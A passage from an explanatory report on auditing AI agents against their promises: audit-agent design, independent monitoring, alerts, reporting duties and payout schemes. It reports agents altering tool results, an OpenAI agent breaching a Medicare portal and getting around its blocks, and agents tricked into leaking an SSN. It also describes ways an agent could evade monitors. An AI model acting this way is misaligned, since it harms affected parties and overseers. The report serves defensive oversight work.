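| Reach a percentage over a period (P5) | The time of every request and answer | Once the period and the last answer's time limit are over | Missing requests distort the percentage |
| Treat like cases alike (P7) | Facts and decisions from many sessions | Broken: at the first conflicting pair. Kept: not provable from a sample | Misses pairs that have not occurred; wrongly recorded facts cause false alarms |
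| Use data only for a stated purpose (P4) | Every use of the data, and a model of the task | Broken: when no good plan for the purpose explains the use. Kept: not provable from the log | Misses hidden second purposes; clumsy queries cause false alarms |
| Never mislead (P6) | All messages and full tool results | At the close, because the agent may correct itself | The judge's misses and false alarms |

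## How an audit agent is built and kept independent

A separate program should judge whether the refund agent kept its promises. Asking the agent at the end of each session would be easier, but its answer would be poor evidence even if it had no motive to lie, because the mistake that causes a breach often distorts the agent's account of it too. If the agent refunded order 18 because it thought the approval for order 17 covered both orders, it will report that it had approval for both. Hidden instructions that make an agent misuse data can also control what it reports. A self-check may still prompt the agent to send a forgotten confirmation.

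### Collector, log store, checker and notifier

An audit agent has four parts, which can run as one program or on separate machines. The second refund in the example trace passes through them as follows:

1. The collector receives a copy of the call (refund order 18, $40) and of its result ("paid") from the harness. It looks for an approval of order 18 in the supervisor's system, finds none, and passes on a record with these facts and the time.
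2. The log store numbers the record 3, links it to the previous record by a hash and saves it. It then passes the record and the hash to the checker.
3. The checker moves the P1 automaton for order 18 from "waiting" to "broken" and the P3 automaton from "clear" to "owed". It passes on the verdict "P1 broken at event 3", together with the version of the rule and the hash.
4. The notifier turns this verdict into an alert. It sends nothing about P3, which is still pending.

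P1 remains broken at events 4 and 5, so the notifier has to keep a record that it has already reported the breach. At the close, the checker gives the notifier a second verdict, that the agent broke P3, and the notifier sends another alert.

For P6, a judge replaces the checker. The other three parts do not need a language model and are safer without one. The collector should copy fields, but a model might summarise them.

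If the collector crashes, the checker receives no records and the notifier sends no alerts, just as on a day when the agent keeps every promise. The collector should therefore report at fixed intervals how many records it has sent, even if the number is zero. If a report doesn't arrive, or its number differs from the log store's count, the notifier should raise an alarm about the audit agent itself.

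### In the path, beside the agent or after the session

Where the shop places these four parts determines whether they block, detect or audit.

| | In the path of each call | Beside the agent, on a copy of events | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | The proposed call and everything before it | Calls and results as they arrive | The whole session, and other sessions |
| What the auditor can stop | The refund on order 18 | Later actions in the session | Nothing in that session |
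| Delay for the agent | Every call waits for the check | Almost none | None |
| Earliest verdict on the refund | Before the money leaves | Just after the money leaves | After the close |
| If the auditor fails | Calls stop, or go ahead unchecked | The agent carries on, and events queue up or get lost | The verdict comes late |

An auditor in the path can hold each call until the log store has saved it, so every call that runs through the harness is in the log. But the shop has to decide in advance whether calls stop or go ahead when the auditor is down. An auditor that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. If calls stop, no customer gets a refund during those minutes. If they go ahead, the agent can pay refunds without a check, although a later audit can still examine them if the collector kept working. The shop could stop refunds during an outage and still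 allow harmless calls, such as looking up an order.

*Auditable Agents* divides audit mechanisms into three classes by when they operate. "Detect" means inspecting code and configuration before deployment, although the word usually means watching an agent at work. This inspection could reveal that the shop's refund tool has no approval step, but not that the agent later refunded order 18. "Enforce" means checking each call before it runs and recording the decision. "Recover" means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. There is no separate class for an auditor that reads a copy of events during the session.

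For enforcement, the paper cites tests of Aegis, a gate that allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, a small delay compared with the seconds a language model takes. The judges in AgentPex take over two minutes per trace, so they should run after the session.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set. Even if those were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and such errors add up over a long session.

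The evidence for the other two classes is less direct. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, and the paper argues only that projects with such flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. For recovery, it cites a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. From the text alone, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (the units in which a model writes) to the right agent. With all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. At the refund shop, the method could help establish which of several agents wrote a confirmation, but not whether anyone had approved the refund.

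### CFEngine's reports on itself

Software agents reported on their promises long before language models could. CFEngine, the data-centre software that inspired promise theory, dates from 1993. On each computer, a program called cf-agent reads a policy and tries to bring the computer to the state the policy describes, according to Debian's manual. CFEngine's *Enterprise Reporting* states that the agent records each promise as kept, repaired or not kept, and stores the result locally. CFEngine's *Reporting architecture* describes a separate process that collects new data from each computer every five minutes. For each promise, CFEngine can then show the percentage of runs in which a computer kept it, with a margin of uncertainty.

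CFEngine thus separates the collection of reports from the work, but the program that repairs the computer also decides whether the repair succeeded. This is less risky than it would be for refunds because of a property that Burgess calls convergence. Applying a promise brings the computer to the promised state from any starting point, and applying it again changes nothing, so the next run can correct a failed repair. Refunds are not convergent, because issuing one again pays the customer twice and no later run can turn an unapproved refund into an approved one.

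Repeating a test doesn't help if the test is wrong. A cf-agent that checks the wrong file will report "kept" at every run, and the central database will show 100% compliance.

### Agents that justify their actions

Cederquist and colleagues designed their 2005 audit logic for parties that share data without trusting one another and have no common gatekeeper. Nothing blocks an action when it happens. An authority may later ask an agent to justify what it did, and the agent must then supply a formal proof that it had permission. The authority only has to check the proof, which a simple program can do.

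The refund shop could state the permission as "if the supervisor approves order x, the agent may refund order x". The agent's proof for order 17 would cite the approval. The agent has no approval for order 18, so it cannot construct a proof and fails the audit.

The 2005 logic shifts the burden of proof to the agent. If the log of approvals is lost, a careful checker returns "undecidable", but under this logic the agent fails unless it kept its own evidence. An agent may leave an action out of its log, but it then has to justify that action without citing any of the conditions that held at the time, so it has a reason to keep good records. Cederquist and colleagues show that an agent always passes if it establishes its permission before each action and logs what it relied on. The rule would be harsh on a customer-service agent whose harness loses records, but it suits a company that controls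 its own logging.

The audit can also move up the chain of approvals. If the agent cites the supervisor's approval to justify the refund on order 17, the authority can ask the supervisor to justify that approval. The authority need not be a fixed institution, and ordinary agents can fill the role. The researchers implemented the proof checking but left secure logging and communication to future work.

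### Witnesses that replay a log

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) supplied many of the missing mechanisms for networks of computers run by different organisations. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and several other nodes serve as its witnesses.

When one node sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its log, and the recipient returns a signed hash of its own log with the acknowledgement. Each side then has proof that the other recorded the exchange. The nodes forward these hashes to the witnesses, which check that each node's hashes fit a single log. If the shop showed its accountant a log without the refund on order 18 and showed the customer a log with it, each log might look correct alone, but the signed hashes would not fit a single log.

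The witnesses also fetch each node's new log entries and run the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the node's software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, they label the node "exposed". The evidence consists of signed records, so any other node can repeat the check without trusting the witness. If a node doesn't answer, the witnesses label it only "suspected", because the network may be slow, and the node can clear itself by answering later. Under the system's assumptions, no correct node is ever exposed.

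One of these assumptions is that the software always gives the same output for the same inputs. A language model usually doesn't, so a different reply on replay would prove nothing. If the log recorded the model's outputs, witnesses could still replay the harness and the checker using those outputs as inputs. They could then confirm that the harness ran the calls the model proposed and that the checker reached the right verdicts. They would have to judge the model's own choices against the promises, written as rules, instead of against the reference copy.

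PeerReview also cannot detect a fault that affects no message to a correct node, and it cannot easily verify whether a node reports outside facts accurately. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A shop's collector could misreport an approval in the same way, and the witnesses would need the supervisor's own records to detect it.

### AudAgent

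*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes an auditor that runs on the user's computer and checks an agent against its provider's privacy policy. The paper assumes that the program coordinating the agent also runs on that computer, while the language model and some tools run in the cloud. These cloud services receive only what the agent sends them, but that may be more than the policy allows.

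The first of AudAgent's four components translates the policy. Several language models independently list each type of data, how the provider collects it, why it uses it, who receives it and how long it keeps it. AudAgent retains the entries that enough models agree on. If M models are each right with probability α, their errors are independent, and an entry is as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, then the probability that an entry with m votes is right is

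1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α)<sup>2m − M</sup>).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an entry that gets three votes has a 94% chance of being correct. Zheng and colleagues call this independence an idealisation, since the models may share training data. Voting can also discard a correct entry. Only DeepSeek found the category "temporary chat data", which OpenAI's policy mentions in its section on retention, so a threshold of three votes removes it.

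The second component labels data as the agent works. Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, searches messages for personal data such as email addresses. AudAgent records whether the user supplied the item directly, whether it is relevant to the task, which tool received it and how long ago it was collected. An item counts as relevant if it appears again during the task, for instance in a tool call. An address that the agent passes to a marketing tool would meet this definition, so only the check on recipients could flag it. AudAgent is therefore a weak test of a promise like P4.

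The third component compares the labels with the policy. A policy may mention "contact information" where Presidio finds an email address, so AudAgent uses a hierarchy of terms to match the two. It then runs one automaton per data type. For an email address, the automaton might allow direct collection, use in the task, and disclosure to Google's office software within 30 days. AudAgent treats disclosure to any other recipient as a violation, along with any sensitive data that the policy does not mention. The 30-day check detects only data that reappears in the agent's traffic, because AudAgent cannot inspect what the provider keeps on its servers.

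The fourth component displays the agent's messages as a diagram in a web browser, with suspected violations in red. AudAgent can also block these violations, which makes it part of the agent's operation rather than a separate observer.

In one demonstration, a user gave an agent the email address of a friend, Bob, and asked it to find out more about him. The agent tried to send the address to a web search tool, and AudAgent flagged the call. The call broke a rule the user had added, although Anthropic's policy allowed collecting and processing Bob's data.

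In the second demonstration, all four agents tested refused to enter a US social security number into a web search. When the researchers presented the search tool as a tool for saving files, the agents based on Claude and Gemini used it, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. An agent deceived in this way would also wrongly certify that it had sent nothing to the web. AudAgent blocked such calls with a built-in rule that was not in the providers' policies, so neither demonstration shows a provider breaking its published promise.

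The researchers also measured how well AudAgent identifies types of personal data, with 100 texts from each of two collections:

| Collection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 86% | 75% |
| Presidio-research | 64% | 52% |

If AudAgent overlooks a piece of personal data, such as an email address, it starts no automaton and cannot flag where the data goes. Zheng and colleagues describe the labelling as highly accurate, but it misses between a quarter and a half of the personal data. An alert is therefore more useful than the absence of one, which cannot certify that an agent kept a privacy promise. AudAgent added a modest 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task, plus an average start-up time of 3.7 seconds.

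### Conditions of independence

AudAgent belongs to the user, not to the company whose policy it checks. The refund shop would run its own auditor, so it would have to create that separation deliberately.

The auditor needs its own credentials. If it shared an account with the refund agent, nobody could tell from the records which of them had changed a setting, and a manipulated agent could send an all-clear in the auditor's name. The auditor needs only read access to orders, payments and approvals. Because it cannot issue or approve refunds, a faulty auditor can give wrong verdicts but cannot cause a breach of P1. An auditor in the path also needs the power to refuse a call.

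The refund agent must not be able to edit the log, the rules or the alert settings. If it could raise the limit in the rule for P2 from $100 to $1,000, it could avoid detection without editing the log.

A judge should run on a different model from the refund agent, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two agents on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. A checker avoids this problem because it doesn't use a model, although whoever wrote its rules may have misread the promise.

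The hardest condition to meet is that the auditor and the agent have different owners. A shop that owns both can switch the auditor off during a busy week or ignore its alerts. The payment company, an insurer or a consumer group could run the auditor instead, but it would need a contract giving it access to customers' data. An outside owner may also have interests of its own. An insurer that pays for each proven breach benefits if the auditor misses some, and a customer who receives the payout benefits if it finds too many. An outside auditor that gets all its records from the shop's collector can be no more reliable than that collector.

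### Who checks the auditor

In promise theory, an auditor's verdict is another agent's assessment, and the shop, the customer and the payment company each decide how to treat it. Burgess describes assessment as an agent's "semantic vulnerability" because others can manipulate it. For example, a customer might write in the chat that the supervisor approved order 18 by telephone. A judge that reads the chat may accept the claim, but the message does not affect a checker that reads only the supervisor's system.

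Burgess also holds that whoever relies on a promise is responsible for planning for its failure, for instance by having a second supplier. By this principle, the shop should not depend on a single auditor. The principle is hard on customers, who rarely choose the auditor. Burgess says that an agent with no alternative has given up its independence.

Publishing the evidence lets others repeat the audit. For P1, the shop could give the log, the rule and the checker's code to a second party, who would run the check and either get the same verdict or find the error. Repeating the check cannot reveal an event missing from the log or show that the rule matches the promise. For P6, repeating the audit is less conclusive, because the same judge may answer differently the second time or repeat its mistake.

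Several auditors can examine the same sessions instead. Suppose two auditors each have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, with independent errors. In the example of 1,000 sessions with 20 breaches, the shop could combine their alerts in two ways:

| Rule for acting | Correct alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Either auditor reports a breach | 19.8 | 95.6 |
| Both auditors report a breach | 16.2 | 2.5 |

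The shop might review a session when either auditor reports a breach, and penalise someone automatically only when both do. Real auditors share some errors, especially if they read the same faulty log, so the improvement would be smaller.

PeerReview needs only one honest party among a node and its witnesses, because a single witness can present evidence that everyone else can check. Haeberlen and colleagues calculate how many witnesses make this likely. If a share φ of N nodes is faulty and the acceptable probability that some node has only faulty witnesses is P, each node needs

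ln(1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/N</sup>) / ln φ

witnesses, rounded up. For 1,000 nodes, 10% of them faulty, and P = 1%, five are enough. The calculation assumes that witnesses fail independently, so it would not hold for five judges that run on one model.

A selfish witness might also skip checking another party's log and report that all is well, because the check takes computing time and may not benefit the witness. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents an accountability protocol for networks with selfish nodes. The shop can test its own auditors by occasionally giving them sessions with a known breach, without telling them which sessions these are. If an auditor detects all of 20 such breaches, the shop can be 95% confident that the auditor misses no more than about 14% of breaches of that kind.

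## Reporting a breach and acting on the report

Once the checker has found that the agent refunded order 18 without approval, someone has to learn of it and act. An alert containing only "policy violation in refund session" would force the recipient to repeat the whole investigation.

### What an alert contains

A useful alert names the promise, the event that broke it, the evidence, whether the agent or its environment failed, how certain the verdict is, and what the recipient should do. For order 18, the shop's audit agent could send this:

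- Promise: P1, approval before every refund (rule version 2)
- Event: refund of $40 on order 18 by refund agent version 3, 5 October, 14:02:11; the payment system returned "paid"
- Evidence: record 3 of the session's log, with its hash; the supervisor's system holds an approval for order 17 and none for order 18
- What failed: the agent (the approval service answered throughout the session)
- Confidence: fixed rule, no language model; reviewers confirmed 46 of the last 50 alerts from this rule
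- Requested action: stop refunds in this session now; by 16:00, recover the $40 or accept the loss

To respect P4, the alert points to the log instead of copying the customer's file. The alert includes the rule's track record because a fixed rule gives a verdict without a probability. If a judge gave the verdict, it could give its own confidence level instead.

An alert should give the time of each failure, because ContrAgent's final value can omit a breach by the agent. For each contract, ContrAgent returns one of three values: the assumption about the environment has failed, the agent has broken its guarantee, or neither has happened so far. By the definitions in Xiao and colleagues, if both failures have occurred by the end of the session, the value is "assumption failed", even if the agent broke its guarantee first. Suppose a contract assumes that the approval service is available, the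 agent pays more than the authorised amount at event 3, and the service goes down at event 7. The final value is then "assumption failed", which does not show the agent's earlier breach.

### Who receives the alert

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent | Send a missing confirmation, stop before the next refund | Someone may have manipulated it |
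| The shop's staff | Stop the agent, recover money, correct a faulty rule | They may prefer to ignore the alert |
| The affected customer | Check the order, complain, file a claim | A false alert causes needless worry |
| An outside auditor | Repeat the check, compare it with other records | Needs access to customers' data |
| An authority | Investigate, order changes, impose penalties | Acts slowly and needs a legal basis |

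The refund agent can react to an alert within seconds, which suits a promise like P3 while the session is still open. But the alert also shows the agent which behaviour the monitor detects. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, METR's investigators, cited by Hua and colleagues, found agents altering the results of their tool calls. Any alert to the agent should therefore also go to the staff.

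Customers should hear about confirmed breaches that affect them. The customer of order 18 lost nothing when the agent paid $40 without approval, but is affected by the missing confirmation. An outside auditor can receive every alert with the log hashes, so the shop cannot later deny that an alert existed.

### When breaches are rare

Suppose the shop grows to 10,000 runs a day and 1% of them contain a breach. If its monitor has VIGIL's recall of 95.8% and false-alarm rate of 10%, it detects about 96 of the 100 breaches and also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean runs. The table below shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate, assuming each alert takes five minutes to review.

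| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 | 990 | 9% | 90 hours |
| 1% | 96 | 99 | 49% | 16 hours |
| 0.1% | 96 | 10 | 91% | 9 hours |

In VIGIL's own test, precision was about 90% at the same recall and the same 10% false-alarm rate. The number of correct alerts for each false one is

(runs with a breach / runs without) × (recall / false-alarm rate).

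The test had 72 runs with a breach and 80 without, a ratio of 0.9, so there are 0.9 × 9.58 = 8.6 correct alerts per false one. At the shop, there are (100/9,900) × 9.58 = 0.097, or roughly one correct alert for every ten false ones. The monitor determines only the second factor, 9.58, so its precision on a benchmark doesn't carry over to the shop.

Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over better, but only if the shop's sessions resemble the test runs. Both are also estimates. Eight false alarms in 80 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, or 500 to 1,800 false alerts a day.

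For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the breach rate. A stricter monitor that detected only half as many breaches, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would produce 48 correct alerts and 10 false ones. It would be a poor audit tool because it would miss over half of the breaches, but its alerts would be a better basis for stopping an agent automatically.

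The shop also can't infer the breach rate from the number of alerts. With a false-alarm rate of 11%, an agent that never broke a promise would set off 1,100 alerts a day, slightly more than the 1,086 in the first row of the table.

### Severity, repeated alerts and human review

The shop should rank alerts by the harm at stake and by whether anyone can still limit it. Unapproved refunds belong near the top, and a person on duty should learn of them at once, because they may recur in the next session. A missing confirmation can wait until the afternoon. Each alert should record severity and confidence in separate fields, since a low-confidence alert about a $5,000 loss may deserve attention before a high-confidence one about a missing confirmation.

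Software can merge repeated alerts. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes a waiting period before the product repeats an alert for the same agent, type of anomaly and verdict. The waiting period is an hour by default and can be as short as one minute. If the refund agent made 30 unapproved refunds in an hour, the staff would receive one alert instead of 30.

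Each of those refunds is still a separate breach, so the shop would want the alert to include a running count and a list of orders. Merging alerts can also hide a real breach. MuleSoft's matching does not use order numbers, so a false alert at 14:00 could suppress a correct one about another order at 14:40.

Grouping alerts by their cause saves more work. Most of Hua and colleagues' false alarms came from recipients named only in free text. A reviewer who saw these alerts together could have the harness fixed once instead of dismissing each one.

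In MuleSoft's product, a person reviews a flagged agent's history and then quarantines the agent, clears the flags or leaves the case in the queue. The product logs who made the decision. Requiring this review before any quarantine protects harmless agents but lets a harmful one continue until somebody opens the case.

People who see many false alarms tend to stop examining alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. At a precision of 9%, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 91% of the time, so the share of correct decisions wouldn't reveal the problem. The evaluations of VIGIL and of Hua and colleagues' system measured the monitors' errors but not human reviewers' errors, and MuleSoft's documentation has no figures on reviewers' errors, so it is uncertain how strongly alert fatigue affects the review of alerts about AI agents. The shop could measure the effect by mixing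 alerts about known breaches into the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers confirm on quiet and busy days.

### The Medicare case

The detection delay runs from the breach until the agent's operator learns of it. The notification delay runs from then until the operator informs the affected party. An audit agent can shorten the detection delay, but notification usually depends on people's decisions.

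In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of this timeline:

| Date | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
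| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 5 |

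Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Both dates can be correct because the agent entered the portal around 4 or 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. At the Medicare portal, it made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal holds only aggregated data, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government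 health portal* (2026).

Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. A monitor could check the agent's trace as it works for a series of refusals followed by success through another route. OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The government's systems did not detect the intrusion.

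Similarly, OpenAI didn't notice the July attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

OpenAI's email had much of what an alert should, including a description of what the agent had done and an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to a public tip address that the agency's security team checked once a day. The team then spent several days investigating whether the vulnerability existed. The agency would probably have acted faster on an email to its head of security with the words "our agent entered your server on 19 June".

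### Duties to report

No Australian rule set a deadline for OpenAI's notice. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a requirement to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech account of a Reuters story.

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as decided, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not yet set the reporting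 period, and it expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The Australian Government gives its agencies guidance on their own AI agents in an addendum to its AI technical standard. Agencies must continuously monitor each agent and its interactions with its environment (criterion AGT.8.1), which may include checking that the agent follows predefined rules and stays within its permitted scope. They should also set up a "control tower", a central layer that oversees all their agents and keeps audit trails (AGT.8.2). The addendum gives no starting date for these criteria, which do not require an agency to notify anyone outside it.

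Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, within 10 days after a death, and within 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Like the Act's logging duty, this duty should have little practical effect before December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Since August 2025, Article 55 has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A $40 refund without approval would not count as a serious incident under either article.

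Deadlines of this kind start when the provider learns of the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of the incident. A company that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn of an incident and so never have to report it. A reporting duty therefore works best together with a duty to monitor, such as AGT.8.1.

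Enforcement can also depend on someone reporting the breach. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion.

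### Correction, suspension and rollback

Some responses need no human decision. The refund agent can send a missing confirmation itself before the close, but it cannot correct a breach of P1.

Suspending an agent prevents further breaches. MuleSoft's "kill switch" cuts a quarantined agent off from its language model, and staff can lift the block. The switch works only on connections where the operator has installed it. The shop could instead block only the refund tool, so the agent could still answer questions.

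Whether to suspend automatically depends on the precision of the alerts. If an alert is correct with probability p, suspension prevents a loss L when the alert is correct, and it costs C when the alert is false, then suspension pays if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

For suspension to be worthwhile, the loss it prevents has to be about ten times the cost of a needless suspension at a precision of 9%, but only about equal to that cost at 49%. This favors automatic suspension after large refunds and human review after small ones.

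Rollback restores the earlier state. It works for a file with stored versions or a database with a recent backup, but the shop cannot simply undo a payment to a customer. If damage remains, the provider can pay compensation, though at present this depends largely on contracts and goodwill. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

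### A claim in Verifiable Agent Insurance

Hua and colleagues designed Verifiable Agent Insurance to make compensation depend on a rule instead. Suppose the shop rents its refund agent from a vendor, who backs P1 with money. A claim then proceeds as follows, with invented amounts:

1. The vendor registers the rule for P1 and a payout of $100 with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. It deposits a reserve of $1,000. The contract stores hashes of the rule and its parameters, so the vendor cannot change them unnoticed.
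2. Before each session, the vendor registers the session, the shop's payout address and the key for checking the session's signed checkpoints.
3. The shop learns of the unapproved refund, for instance from its own audit agent. It files a claim with its newest signed checkpoint and a bond of $10, which discourages unfounded claims. The contract sets aside $100 from the reserve.
4. The vendor has three days to send the trace and the parameters to an independent verifier.
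5. The verifier compares them with the stored hashes and the shop's checkpoint, then runs the rule.
6. If the rule finds a breach, the contract pays the shop $100 and returns the bond. Otherwise, the $100 goes back to the reserve and the vendor receives the bond.

If the vendor sends no trace within three days, or sends one that doesn't match the hashes or the checkpoint, the verifier rules against the vendor and the shop receives the same payout. Without this rule, a vendor could defeat any claim by losing the log. The rule also means that a payout doesn't prove the agent broke its promise.

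If the verifier gives no verdict within ten days, the shop can withdraw its claim, recover the bond and file again. If the reserve is empty, claims wait in the order they were filed until new money arrives.

The shop must find the breach and file a claim no later than 30 days after the vendor publishes the session's final hash or retires the promise, whichever comes first. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the access and OpenAI's notice, so an affected user who relied on that notice would have missed such a deadline.

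Hua and colleagues tested 16 claims on a public blockchain. In 14 of them, nobody had deleted a record. Six of those 14 concerned approved actions, and the user received no payout. The other eight involved a breach or inconsistent evidence, and the user won all of them. Filing a claim cost about half a US cent in fees, and the verdict cost less. The tests show that the software settles claims as designed. But the payouts were worth far less than a cent, so the tests don't show how people would behave if the payouts were larger.

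### Recourse

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a system called Recourse that repairs damage caused by an AI agent, then pays for any damage that remains. It covers actions that the operator had allowed but that went wrong, such as deleting too many rows from a database.

Before the agent acts, the operator registers a contract that specifies the permitted resources, the repair program, the kinds of loss covered, a formula for the payout and a deposit. Suppose the formula is $5 per lost row plus $2 per minute of downtime. The agent deletes 500 rows too many, the repair program restores 480 of them from a backup, and the database is down for 30 minutes. The payout is 20 × $5 + 30 × $2 = $160. The paper's own database example caps the payout at $1,000 and requires a deposit of ten times that.

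If the database provider signed the records of the damage and the repair, the claim for payment succeeds unless somebody disputes it within a set period. If only the operator's software signed them, the claim goes to arbitration. Recourse excludes harm that nobody can limit or measure in advance, such as leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation.

| | Verifiable Agent Insurance | Recourse |
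|---|---|---|
| Reason for payment | The trace breaks a registered rule, or the provider withholds it | An allowed action caused measurable damage |
| Amount | Fixed for each promise | Calculated from the remaining damage, up to a cap |
| Setup | One recorder for all tools | A recorder and a repair program for each kind of action |
| Unapproved $40 refund | Covered | Excluded if the payment is irreversible |

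In a simulation with artificial faults, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% on average, compared with permission checks and local repair. Much of that reduction came from running fewer harmful actions, rather than from payouts. In one published comparison, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts covered 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 units of harm never occurred. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout formula produced identical losses, so the blockchain doesn't reduce the harm, but it adds protection against an operator who refuses to pay.

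Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that an undisputed claim would cost $278 on Base, the network that Hua and colleagues also used, but they assume a fee per unit of computation thousands of times higher than Hua and colleagues' measured costs imply. At the fee those measurements imply, the claim would cost about three cents.

### Limits and abuse of payouts

A fixed payout may be unrelated to the size of the loss. Hua and colleagues describe an agent that sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320. A rule capping payments would have identified the breach without anyone having to determine what the agent intended, but the user would have received only the agreed sum. Verifiable Agent Insurance also pays at most once per promise in each session, so a user would receive the same payout for twenty unapproved refunds in one session as for one.

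False alarms lead to payouts because the verifier applies the same rule that raised them. With the 10,000 daily runs and the error rates of Hua and colleagues' benchmark rules, about nine in ten sessions that qualified for a payout would contain no real breach. A provider would therefore register only narrow rules that rarely raise false alarms, and users would get no payout for many real breaches.

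A reserve can also run out when a single fault affects many sessions. The vendor's $1,000 covers ten claims, which could accumulate in under three hours at 100 breaches a day. Recourse has the same weakness. In its simulation, a deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen.

Payouts give users a reason to provoke breaches. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever a user tells it. A provider that knows how to trigger breaches reliably could also do so in its own sessions and collect its own reserve before its customers file their claims. Customers can check the reserve before each session, but it may be gone by the time they need it.

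Under Recourse, claimants can exaggerate their losses, and the quick route to payment depends on someone having enough reason to check and dispute such claims. When nobody did so in the simulation, losses rose to about five times their normal level. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect this risk to persist for small claims, because a successful dispute earns too little to justify the work.
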